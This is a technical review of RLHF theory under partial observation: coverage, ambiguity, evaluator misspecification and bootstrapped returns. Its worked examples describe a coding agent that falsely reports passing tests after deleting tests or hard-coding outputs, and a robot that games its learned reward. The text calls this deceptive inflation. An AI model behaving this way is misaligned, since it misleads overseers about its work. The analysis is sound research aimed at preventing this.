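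A better bound is available because the proof of Theorem 6.9 also works with the belief error averaged over all comparisons, although this can as much as double ζ. The comparisons are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the average error to 0.08 + 0.012 = 0.092 in the same example. This limit goes to zero as the model improves and the number of comparisons grows. But 0.092 is still well above 0.013, so a model with errors of 0.01 isn't good enough.

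The theorem also does not lead to a useful bound on a policy's value. Zolnouri and Cayci derive a bound for the policy that generated the data by converting the error in the weights to Euclidean distance. The conversion divides by √ζ, which turns the regularisation term into 2·r_v, the largest possible distance between two admissible weight vectors. The resulting bound on the error in value is never below 2·B_r·r_v/(1 − γ), but the error stays within that limit for any admissible weights, learned or not. Zolnouri and Cayci leave the step from the learned reward to a trained policy for future work.

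### Whose beliefs do the choices follow?

Theorem 6.9 assumes that the evaluator's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with returns computed from the true model's beliefs. The evaluator must therefore have the same observations as the learner, interpret them perfectly, and judge each step only by what the observations had shown up to then. For example, if the last message reveals that the user was confused all along, an evaluator who uses this to judge earlier replies violates the assumption.

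The assumption can fail even when the evaluator knows more than the learner. In the motivating example, the evaluator may be the user, who knows their own mood. Suppose that, given the messages, the first of two conversations is equally likely to be better by 4 or worse by 2. The average difference is 1, so the theorem assumes that the user picks the first conversation 73% of the time. But the user knows whether the first conversation is better, and picks it 98% of the time when it is and 12% when it isn't, for an average of 55%. A learner that inverts the sigmoid infers a difference of 0.2 instead of 1, and more comparisons will not correct this error.

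A mistaken evaluator can cause a similar error. Suppose a tutoring program explains a proof and the student answers "I see". The evaluator believes there is a 90% chance that the student understood, but the correct belief is 60%. If understanding is worth 1, the evaluator gives the explanation a score of 0.9. A learner that uses the correct belief divides that score by 0.6 and infers that understanding is worth 1.5.

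The theorem does not cover this evaluator, even if we read "the true model" as the evaluator's own model of the hidden process. The last stage allows this reading, because the learner can fit the weights using any beliefs close to those behind the choices, wherever they come from. But the earlier stages do not, because recorded runs do not reveal the evaluator's model. EM would converge to the wrong model for this purpose, and more data would make it better or worse only by accident.

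A weaker guarantee holds when the evaluator's model is only slightly wrong, because Theorem 4.1 applies to anyone who filters with such a model. If the evaluator's model and the learner's model each have errors of 0.01 in the first mood example, both sets of beliefs are within 0.08 of the correct ones on average, and so within 0.16 of each other. The proof of Theorem 6.9 still works with this larger belief error. The learner can reduce its own contribution to the error by collecting more runs, but the evaluator's contribution remains. Someone has to supply a limit on the evaluator's error from outside, as with the belief matrix in the setting with unlimited data ("How wrong may the assumed beliefs be?").

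Even a learner that knew the evaluator's model perfectly would need a second model. It would interpret the evaluator's choices using the evaluator's beliefs, and decide how to act using accurate beliefs. Lang and Forré's proposal to use two copies of a network has the same structure.

### An evaluator with a hidden internal state

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where the environment is visible but the reward is affected by the evaluator's hidden internal state, such as an emotional reaction to a text. The evaluator may give feedback at several points during a run.

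Their guarantees bound regret directly. The learner tries one policy per run and adds up how much worse each was than the best one. One of their algorithms, POR-UCRL, keeps track of all models that are consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the highest value under any of them. Over K runs of H steps, with S states, A actions and p points of feedback per run, its regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

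(pS√(HA) + C)·√K

where C measures how complex the possible rewards are. The average regret per run therefore shrinks as 1/√K. A learner that treated every possible history as a separate state would have a first term that grows exponentially with H.

The main assumption Kausik and colleagues make is that the internal state is a deterministic function of the visible history, from a class of functions that the learner knows. The only thing hidden about the person is then which function applies, and the learner can infer that. This excludes a user who starts a conversation in a bad mood for reasons the history doesn't show. Zolnouri and Cayci allow such a user, but they require the hidden state to follow the Markov property, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value and the action. Kausik and colleagues do not require this of the internal state.

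The complexity term C can still be very large. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. If the learner finds out only at the end whether the lock has opened, any algorithm has a regret of at least order √(A^H·K). With six digits and ten options, A^H is a million. If a click confirms each correct digit, the learner can find them one at a time. An algorithm called GOLF can use these clicks, and they prove a bound for it that depends on A instead of A^H in this example.

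The analysis also covers comparisons, where the learner shows two runs and wants both to be good. If the learner treated the margin of victory as a reward and reused an algorithm for ratings, it would pair a good policy with a terrible one, because that gives the largest margin. Instead, it considers only policies that could still be the best and picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

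In this framework, however, the person's satisfaction is the goal by definition. An evaluator's false belief that all tests have passed is an internal state that depends on the visible history, so the framework can model it. The algorithm then learns to maximise J_obs, the expected return as the evaluator judges it. Under this definition, the algorithm's regret can be close to zero even if the policy it finds shows deceptive inflation.

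## Can a policy be good enough when the learned return is not right everywhere?

A learned return can be wrong for many runs and still lead to a good policy if its errors do not distort the comparison between the best policy and the one training selects.

### Comparisons that the ambiguity cannot change

Let P_π(ξ) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory ξ, so that J(π) = P_π · G. A learner with exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons still has to choose among the returns G + G′ + c, where G′ is in the ambiguity. Under such a return, π beats another policy π′ by

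(P_π − P_π′) · (G + G′ + c) = J(π) − J(π′) + (P_π − P_π′) · G′

The constant cancels, as before. If P_π − P_π′ is orthogonal to the ambiguity, the last term is zero for every G′, and all compatible returns give the same difference in performance between the two policies. If the last term is nonzero for some G′, the ranking is undetermined, because any multiple of G′ is also in the ambiguity and a large enough positive or negative multiple can put either policy ahead.

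When the coding agent reports that all tests pass, the evaluator assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a fixed bug, 0.3 to deleted tests and 0.1 to hard-coded outputs. The feedback reveals only the weighted average of their returns, 3.5, so the learner doesn't know how bad it is to delete tests. The feedback can still determine which of two versions of the agent is better if both versions fix the bug equally often, delete tests equally often and hard-code outputs equally often. This is the case if one version admits failure in all its remaining runs, the other breaks the program in all of its own, and the evaluator recognises both outcomes.

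The learned return can still compare two policies correctly when their hidden outcomes differ, provided that the differences are in the proportions the evaluator expects. Suppose a change to the agent turns 10% of all runs from admitted failures, worth 0, into passing reports. If 6% of all runs change to fixed bugs, 3% to deleted tests and 1% to hard-coded outputs, the gain is 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.35 under every compatible return. If the split is instead 5%, 4% and 1%, the gain is 0.2 under the true returns of 10 for a fixed bug, −5 for deleted tests and −10 for hard-coded outputs. But returns of 57.5, −100 and −10 fit the feedback equally well, and under them the change is a loss of 1.2.

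A learner can check the condition without knowing the true return. It needs the evaluator's beliefs and the frequency of each run under both policies, which it can estimate because it sees complete trajectories.

### Why does the best worst case need a bound?

When the feedback doesn't determine which of two policies is better, a cautious learner can choose the policy with the best worst case over all returns compatible with the feedback. It measures each policy's advantage over a fixed reference policy, π_ref, so that the unknown constant cancels.

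Suppose a coding agent has a careful mode, which fixes the bug in 90% of runs and deletes the tests in 10%, and a fast mode, which does each half the time. Both modes always report that all tests pass. The agent can also admit failure, which the evaluator recognises and values at 0, and this is the reference. A fixed bug is worth x = 10 and deleted tests are worth y = −5. The evaluator, who trusts the agent too much, gives a passing report a 95% chance of being a real fix. The learner therefore knows that 0.95x + 0.05y = 9.25. Solving for x gives the value of each mode in terms of y:

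careful mode: 0.9x + 0.1y = 8.76 + 0.053y

fast mode: 0.5x + 0.5y = 4.87 + 0.474y

The feedback sets no limit on y, so both modes could be arbitrarily bad, and so could any policy that sometimes uses one of them. The learner therefore always admits failure, even though the careful mode is actually worth 8.5. The ambiguity can thus allow arbitrarily high regret, as Lang and colleagues warn.

Now suppose the developer can rule out values of y below −20. The worst cases are then 7.7 for the careful mode and −4.6 for the fast mode, so the learner chooses the careful mode. It makes the same choice for any lower limit above about −166. The limit can therefore be very loose, but it has to come from outside knowledge of what the evaluator values.

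The result also depends on which policy is the reference. If the careful mode is the reference, it is the only policy with a finite worst case, because y could also be very large and positive. Without a bound on rewards, a cautious learner switches from its reference only to a policy whose advantage over it the feedback determines exactly.

This kind of caution comes with a guarantee. Let W(π) be the worst-case advantage of π over the reference. The true return is one of the candidates, so the true advantage of the chosen policy π̂ is at least W(π̂). This is at least W(π⋆), because the learner chose the policy with the highest W. Hence

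J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π⋆) − J(π_ref)] − W(π⋆)

The regret is at most the amount by which the worst candidate understates the advantage of the best policy, π⋆, over the reference policy. If the feedback determines this advantage, the regret is zero, whatever else remains unknown.

### How much does a small average error allow?

With limited data, a learner usually knows at best that its error is small on average. Let P_data(ξ) be the share of the training data that trajectory ξ makes up, and let ε be the average of |Ĝ(ξ) − G(ξ)| over the data, after removing the unknown constant. Suppose that neither π⋆ nor π̂ produces any trajectory more than C times as often as it appears in the data:

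P_π(ξ) ≤ C · P_data(ξ) for every ξ

The number C measures data coverage, and a low C means good coverage. The error in either policy's expected return is at most Cε, so the regret is at most 2Cε.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary here. Since Ĝ rates π̂ at least as highly as π⋆,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ |P_π⋆(ξ) − P_π̂(ξ)| · |G(ξ) − Ĝ(ξ)| ≤ Cε

The last step holds because the difference between two probabilities is never larger than the larger of the two.

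Suppose one trajectory makes up 0.1% of the data and the learner overrates its return by 1, while every other return is exactly right. The average error is 0.001, but a policy that always produces this trajectory has C = 1,000, so the bound on regret is 1. The actual regret can come close to that bound. If the trajectory's true return is 0, its learned return is 1, and the best alternative has a return of 0.99, the learner chooses the trajectory and loses 0.99. If no policy can produce the trajectory in more than 1% of runs, the error changes any policy's estimated value by at most 0.01.

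A developer who wants the bound in advance needs a C that holds for every policy that training might select. This C can be very large for long runs. Suppose each run in the data covers 20 tasks, and each task succeeds or fails at random with equal chance. The roughly one million possible runs are then equally common, and a policy that succeeds at every task has a C of about one million.

### Can a better learner avoid the dependence on coverage?

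A policy cannot in general be good enough when the learned return is wrong in places, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They study problems in which the system gives one answer to each prompt and the learner sees noisy numerical scores of the true reward. They measure a policy's coverage by how rarely its answers occur in the data. For each prompt, they divide 1 by the share of recorded answers that match the policy's answer, then average over prompts.

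The upper bound applies when the true reward equals some function the learner can represent, plus a term that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Let γ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward, ignoring errors that shift all answers to a prompt equally. The policy that picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt then has regret of at most 2γ√(C − 1), where C must cover every answer that some representable function could rank first. In the example with the 0.1% trajectory, γ is about 0.032 and the bound is about 2.

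Their lower bound drops the assumption about what the learner can represent. Let R be the largest possible reward. For any C ≥ 2, any whole number d ≥ 1, any N ≥ Cd scores and any average squared error e ≤ R²/(32C), they construct a problem with two answers per prompt and 2^d candidate reward functions. Coverage is at most C for every policy, and the best candidate has an average squared error of exactly e. Whatever method the learner uses, some true reward gives it an expected regret of at least

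(1/48) · (√(Ce) + R√(Cd/N))

Collecting more scores shrinks the second term but not the first. With R = 1 and C = 1,000, the largest e the theorem allows corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.0056. The proof gives the first term a better constant, about 0.18, so the expected regret is at least 0.031, more than five times the root-mean-square error.

The number of prompts in the construction grows with N, so the theorem does not rule out success on one fixed problem as data accumulate. The theorem also concerns average error. In the constructed problems, the best candidate's largest error on any answer is √(2Ce), at least as large as the unavoidable regret from the first term. A learner with a good bound on its largest error can therefore avoid the amplification. The scores in this theorem are already unbiased, so better evaluators alone would not remove the dependence on coverage.

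A lower average error can also lead to a worse policy. Lee and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts and two answers. With R = 1, the first answer is always better by 0.125, and both answers to the first prompt earn an extra 0.75. In the data, the second answer occurs mostly with the first prompt, so its average score is higher. The learner chooses between two candidates that ignore the prompt. One gives the answers their correct difference but leaves out the extra 0.75, so its average squared error is 0.28. The other gives each answer its average score in the data. Its error is 0.11, but it picks the wrong answer every time and loses 0.125. A learner that fits differences between answers to the same prompt chooses the correct candidate, because the extra 0.75 cancels.

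### When does a good policy provide good coverage?

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage improves automatically if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. The objective is the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which is the average of log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) over the policy's answers a to prompts s.

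Their result requires rewards between 0 and R, and it concerns policies that make no answer more than e^(R/λ) times as likely, or as unlikely, as the reference does. The policy that is best for the penalised objective always meets this condition. If another policy π scores lower than the best one by Δ on this objective, then the coverage of the best policy by data from π is at most

1 + κ · Δ/λ, where κ = (z − 1)²/(z − 1 − log z) and z = e^(2R/λ)

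Coverage here is the probability that the best policy gives an answer divided by the probability that π gives it, averaged over the best policy's answers. A value of 1 means the two policies are the same.

With R = λ = 1, κ is about 9.3, so data from a policy that falls short by 0.1 has a coverage number of at most 1.93. With λ = 0.1, κ is nearly 500 million, and the bound for the same shortfall is useless. Without a penalty, a nearly optimal policy may never give the best answer if another answer is almost as good.

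The shortfall Δ must be measured under the true reward. Huang and colleagues use the result in an algorithm that keeps collecting new comparisons, which follow the Boltzmann formula with the true reward. If the evaluators see only part of each run and judge by the observed return, a policy that scores well provides good coverage of the policy that looks best to them.

### What does a low test error certify?

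Developers often test a learned return on comparisons held out of training. If the same evaluators label them from the same partial view, the test measures how well the learner predicts the observed return, G_obs.

Suppose the test consists of 1,000 comparisons between a hidden CUDA failure and a logged one. In the earlier example, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure about 88% of the time.

| Learned returns (hidden, logged) | Agreement with test labels | Average test loss |
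|---|---|---|
| Observed returns: −2, −4 | 88% | 0.37 |
| True returns: −5, −4 | 12% | 1.19 |

The first row has the lowest possible loss, so a developer who selects models by test error would reject the one that has learned the true return.

With good coverage, a low test error still limits η, the amount by which π̂ falls short of the maximum of J_obs, and so limits how much imperfect training adds to the earlier regret bound. The rest of that bound comes from the evaluator's misjudgements, and more test labels cannot reduce it. A learner that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs faces a similar limit, because the test checks only its predicted ratings and so cannot detect errors that lie in the ambiguity.

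Labels from people who inspect complete runs would test the true return. But a random sample of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing a trajectory that makes up 0.1% of the data. Inspecting runs of the trained policy avoids this problem and gives a direct estimate of J(π̂), but not of how much better π⋆ would have been.

### Pessimism about rare runs

A learner can also discount high scores that rest on little data. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare this approach with standard training. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the weight vector has bounded length, and choices follow the Boltzmann formula with the true reward.

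Zhu and colleagues show that in some cases the policy from standard training loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number n > 1 of comparisons. Their pessimistic learner rates each policy by its lowest value under the weights that remain plausible. If the data cover the best policy well enough, its regret is, with probability 1 − δ, of order

√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

Without pessimism, a learner can choose a bad answer because of a single comparison. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the learner has a million comparisons between them. A third answer, also worth 0, appears in only one comparison, against the good answer. If the third answer wins, which happens 27% of the time with β = 1, standard training ranks it first and the learner gets 0 instead of 1. More comparisons between the first two answers do not prevent this error, but a pessimistic learner treats the third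 answer's score as unreliable.

The guarantee for pessimistic choice requires the data to cover only the best policy, for the same reason as the worst-case guarantee above. In the setting of Lee and colleagues, pessimism replaces the coverage number for all plausible policies with the one for π⋆. If the data contain the best answer half the time but another plausible answer only 0.1% of the time, the regret bound falls by a factor of about 32. However, the learner must know γ in advance and must also know how often the data-collecting policy gives each answer.

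Under partial observation, the assumption about the choices fails. Pessimism guards against sampling error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but more comparisons don't reduce the evaluator's misjudgement. If hidden failures are common in the data, a standard pessimistic learner estimates their value as −2 with almost no uncertainty, so it applies almost no discount. The assumption about features can fail too. Even if the true return is a weighted sum of the features, the observed return need not be, because it depends on what the evaluator notices.

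A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs could instead assume the worst among all returns that fit the comparisons under those beliefs. Data would narrow this set in some directions, but only the assumed bound on the weights would limit it in the ambiguous directions. The learner would therefore be cautious about hidden outcomes no matter how often they occur.

### Staying near a reference policy

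Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask only that the learned reward be correlated with the true one on the behaviour of some base policy. Let r > 0 be this correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let σ_true and σ_learned be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same visits. For any policy that visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits, their Theorem 5.1 states that

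true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [learned gain/σ_learned − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy in average discounted reward per step. The number χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. It is the sum of p²/p₀ over all states and actions, minus 1, where p is the share of the new policy's visits that go to a given state and action, and p₀ is the same share for the base policy.

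The proof scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The learned reward minus r times the true one then has variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the average of this difference can change from the base policy to the new one, and this limit is the square root in the theorem.

The theorem can work even when the evaluator cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones. Suppose a base version of the coding agent fixes the bug in 40% of runs, deletes the tests in 10% and admits failure in 50%. These outcomes have returns of 10, −5 and 0, so the base version's value is 3.5. The evaluator knows these rates, so it gives a passing report an 80% chance of being a real fix and rates it 7. Standard training does not distinguish between always fixing the bug and always deleting the tests, because both always earn a rating of 7.

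If we treat each run as a single action, the correlation is about 0.64. A learner that maximises the right-hand side of the theorem always produces a passing report, but it keeps the base policy's ratio of four fixes to one deletion, because changing the ratio would increase χ² without improving the rating. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.98, and the true gain is 3.5. Because of this caution, the learner earns 7, while an agent that could choose to fix the bug every time would earn 10.

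Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In one, a robot waters tomatoes, but it also gets learned reward for standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants appear watered. The table gives the true reward for three of the environments. Both penalties are based on χ².

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on choice of actions | Penalty on states and actions visited |
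|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| RLHF for a language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty |

The two penalties are the same for a language model that gives one response to each prompt. In longer tasks, small changes in actions can lead to very different states, as happened with glucose control. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that depend only on actions can guarantee an improvement in general. The usual RLHF penalty is one of these, so it offers less protection for agents that work over many steps.

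The results are somewhat optimistic because the table reports each penalty at the strength that produced the highest true reward. A developer with only partial observations could not choose the strength this way.

For the same reason, the main difficulty is establishing r. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a reward model that predicts well on the base policy's behaviour will be correlated with the true reward there, but this assumes the labels reflect the true reward. When the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour, the correlation can be negative, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. In the example, the correlation is negative if the base version deletes tests in 40% of runs and fixes the bug in 10%, while the evaluator still assumes the opposite.

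If the evaluator's beliefs are correct for the base policy, the correlation r between the observed and true returns is the ratio of their standard deviations, so it is positive unless every log gets the same rating. Correct beliefs are more plausible here than during training because the base policy does not change. A developer could also estimate r by fully inspecting a sample of the base policy's runs.

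Even with a known correlation, the theorem may not help find a better policy. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where some policy improves both the true and the learned reward, but the theorem's right-hand side is never above zero. The theorem does not cover behaviour that the base policy never shows, and it guarantees that the learned policy is nearly optimal only if the base policy already is.

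### Buying a few full observations

Full observations remove the need for much of this caution, but they are expensive. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between a few correct labels and many unreliable ones. They used yes-or-no versions of language tasks, such as reading comprehension. A small language model supplied the unreliable labels, at an assumed price of $0.10 each, and a correct label cost $1. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones.

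On average over five tasks, the best plan was to buy only weak labels with budgets up to $64, a mixture with $256 to $512, and only correct labels with $1,024 or more. In a related comparison with a budget of $257, the best mixture was about 90% weak labels (roughly 1,200 weak and 135 correct), so about half the money went to each kind. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 70% for $65 and 87% for $4,097. Buying the correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy at $257 to 79%, but this gain is within the variation between runs.

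Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels were not reliably enough to elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that the range of budgets in which mixing is worthwhile shifts lower as models grow.

These numbers do not carry over directly to reward learning. The experiments measured accuracy on a fixed test set, and nobody trained a policy to exploit the errors in the labels. The weak labels were also informative enough to move the larger model towards the right answers. Evaluators who never notice deleted tests would provide no such information about them, as with the undetected vulnerability. The model may also be confident about the runs that the evaluators misjudge, so choosing examples by its uncertainty could miss them.

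Huang and colleagues propose another way to combine sources of different quality. Their algorithm uses W existing reward models of unknown quality to help choose which answers to show people, while human comparisons determine the final policy. Let Δ_min be the smallest shortfall among the policies that the existing models would lead to. The total regret over T rounds is of order W√T while T is below W²/Δ_min². Once T is well above this, the regret is of order √T, however complex the set of policies is. Both rates omit logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward. The existing models can be wrong almost anywhere, but the human comparisons must reflect the true reward. Under partial observation, the comparisons would therefore have to come from people who see the full runs.

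When the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, cheap and expensive labels complement each other more precisely. Suppose the evaluator gives a passing report an 80% chance of being a real fix and rates it at 7. Cheap comparisons then establish that 0.8x + 0.2y = 7, where x is the return of a fix and y that of deleted tests. One further measurement determines both, but it matters which of the two the developer pays for:

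x = 8.75 − 0.25y

y = 35 − 4x

If people inspect runs with deleted tests and their estimate of y is off by 1, the learner's value for x is off by only 0.25. If they inspect real fixes and their estimate of x is off by 1, the value for y is off by 4. The expensive inspections should therefore go to the outcome the evaluator considers unlikely, because the ratings barely reflect it. The learner can find runs with that outcome itself, because it sees the complete trajectories.

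## Which remaining assumptions fail in practice, and what does each failure cost?

All the guarantees rely on a model of the evaluator that real people don't fit exactly. If people's errors differ slightly from the Boltzmann formula, the inferred returns are only slightly wrong, at least when runs are close in value. But other departures from the model can remove the guarantee altogether. For example, an evaluator who gives a run credit for what they expect to happen next can lead standard training to the worst possible policy, even if everything they believe is true.

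### When people's errors don't follow the formula

The best-known theorems about learning with the wrong choice rule concern demonstrations rather than comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches a person act and infers the reward that best explains the actions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether an almost correct model of the person leads to an almost correct reward.

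Their Theorem 2 shows that it may not when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the assumed model as desired, but whose reward the learner estimates with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This person departs from the model only around the recorded actions. In one example, if the reward lies in a certain small range, the person is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so small that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes overwhelming evidence that the reward lies in that range, and the learner misses this evidence.

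Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they prove a more hopeful result under the extra condition that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters vary. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound.

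The researchers tested this with simulated biases and with data from 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell. But these tests are weak evidence about rewards with many parameters, because the unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad.

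Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a more pessimistic result, also for demonstrations. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. If the observed behaviour can differ even slightly from the model's predictions, no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a distance below 1 between the learned and true rewards.

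This is partly because the distance ignores how strong a preference is. A person who values one option 0.01 above another behaves almost exactly like a person with the opposite preference, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred ranking. The distance counts this reversal as a serious mistake, but the regret from choosing the wrong option is only 0.01.

Their result about discounting is more troubling. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the distance can be 0.5 or more. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can pay 90 now to receive 100 at the next step. They are indifferent, because the deal is worth −90 + 0.9 · 100 = 0 to them. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 can explain the indifference by a payment of 95, which is off by 5. With a payment of 9,000 and a reward of 10,000, the person would still be indifferent, but the error would be 500. The error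 therefore has no limit unless something else limits the rewards. Hong and colleagues prove a linear bound for the same mistake, but they assume that rewards are bounded and that the data determine them uniquely. Skalse and Abate object that the second assumption rarely holds.

A wrong β, on the other hand, is as harmless here as it is for comparisons.

### How much does a wrong choice rule matter for comparisons?

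Comparisons avoid some of these problems. A learner that assigns returns to complete runs doesn't need to know the evaluator's discount factor, because the choices already reflect discounted totals. Each comparison also has only two outcomes, so a small change in behaviour cannot make the recorded choice a billion times as likely unless that choice was already almost impossible.

The learner infers a difference in return from the log-odds of a choice, so the effect of an error in the choice probability depends on where that probability lies on the sigmoid. The table shows what happens when the evaluator's probability of choosing the better run differs by one percentage point from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In the last row, the evaluator sees only a report that they trust with probability 0.55, as in an earlier example, and the learner's model accounts for this.

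| What the evaluator sees | True difference | Boltzmann probability | Actual probability | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1 | 73.1% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| The whole run | 10 | 99.995% | 98.995% | 4.6 |
| A weak report | 1 | 52.5% | 53.5% | 1.40 |

The guarantee therefore degrades gradually for modest differences, but large ones are very hard to recover. Partial observation makes this worse, because a learner that corrects for the evaluator's uncertainty also magnifies the error, here by a factor of 10.

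Such errors can change the learned policy even when the evaluator sees everything. Suppose three runs have returns of 0, 1 and 10, and the data compare the second and third only with the first. The evaluator follows the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so they prefer any run at most 95% of the time. The learner then infers returns of 0, 0.89 and 2.94. If an attempt at the third run succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise leads to the first, its true expected return is 2, but the learner estimates 0.59. The learner therefore chooses the second run, which is certain, and loses 1 in expected return. More comparisons would not correct this, but a learner that allowed for random choices could.

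Errors also do harm if they are more common for some runs than for others. A wrong β is harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose a simple run is worth 2 and a complicated one is worth 3, and people compare each only with a run worth 0. If β is 1 for the simple run but 0.5 for the complicated one, a learner that assumes β is 1 for both infers returns of 2 and 1.5 and wrongly ranks the simple run higher.

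*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulated demonstrations to compare a learner that knew how the simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than any of the irrationalities did when the learner knew about them. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a poor reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better.

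### Evaluators who judge by what will happen next

People often compare parts of runs, such as short clips. Standard training assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip and ignore what comes afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that this is implausible. A person who compares two sequences of chess moves will ask which one leaves the better position, even if all they care about is winning. They therefore model the evaluator's score for a clip as

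r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_(T−1)) + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is the total future reward that the evaluator expects from the last state on. They call this score the bootstrapped return.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that standard training on such choices can lead the learner to treat the evaluator's expectations as rewards. When the evaluator compares single moves from the same state, the starting state's reward cancels, so the choice depends only on V, how much the evaluator expects from each destination. The learner assumes expectations play no role, so with unlimited data it infers V, up to a constant, and uses it as the reward.

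The example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. Each attempt to leave that state succeeds with a small probability ε and leads to an intermediate state worth −1. From there, the system can stay or go on to the goal, which is worth M. It then returns to the common state. The evaluator wants the highest average reward per step. If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy always tries to move on. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 per step. An evaluator who fully understands this system has the following expectations, relative to the common state.

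| State | True reward | Expected future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

A learner that uses the last column as the reward stays in the intermediate state forever. Staying there appears to earn 16.8 per step, while the best policy appears to earn 2.1. But the true reward for staying there is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get.

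In this example, the learner still picks the worst policy even if the inferred reward is 87% true reward and only 13% expectation. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of expectation, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The danger arises when the system cannot reach the rewarding state often but can stay in a worthless state that normally leads to it. The evaluator here already sees everything and has no false beliefs, so neither full observation nor better-informed evaluators would help.

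Marklund and Van Roy propose a learner that can avoid the problem by inferring r and V together from the choices and then training the policy on r alone. Two clips that end at the goal show why this can work. One starts in the intermediate state and moves to the goal, while the other consists of the goal alone. Their scores are −1 + V(goal) and V(goal), so the expectation V(goal) cancels and the comparison reveals the reward of −1.

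Their Alignment Theorem covers this approach in general. It assumes that some reward function describes what the evaluator wants in the long run, and that the evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The imagined future may be completely wrong, as long as the way a clip ends does not affect the average reward the evaluator expects in the very long run. If r and V then reproduce all the evaluator's preferences between clips, r ranks complete futures correctly. In terms of covering models, V supplies the extra features that make up for not knowing what the evaluator expects.

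Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The learner recovered the same reward from both people's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making V larger slowed learning, because expectations then outweighed the rewards in people's choices. Comparing only clips with the same last state sped up learning.

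The richer model is also safe if the evaluator ignores the future, since V is then zero. An earlier alternative, which scores a clip by how close each action is to the best available one, recovers the right reward only if the evaluator has correct beliefs about the environment. But the Alignment Theorem still assumes that the evaluator sees the states in each clip. If they see only a log, the learner must also infer what they believe has already happened.

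### Does it help to show evaluators what happened next?

Another remedy is to wait until the consequences are visible before asking for feedback. *RLHS* gives a short theorem about this. Suppose the evaluator sees N further steps, judges them correctly and ignores the rest. If rewards lie in a range of width w, the evaluator's comparison of two runs differs from a comparison of their complete futures by at most

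γ^(N+1) · w/(1 − γ)

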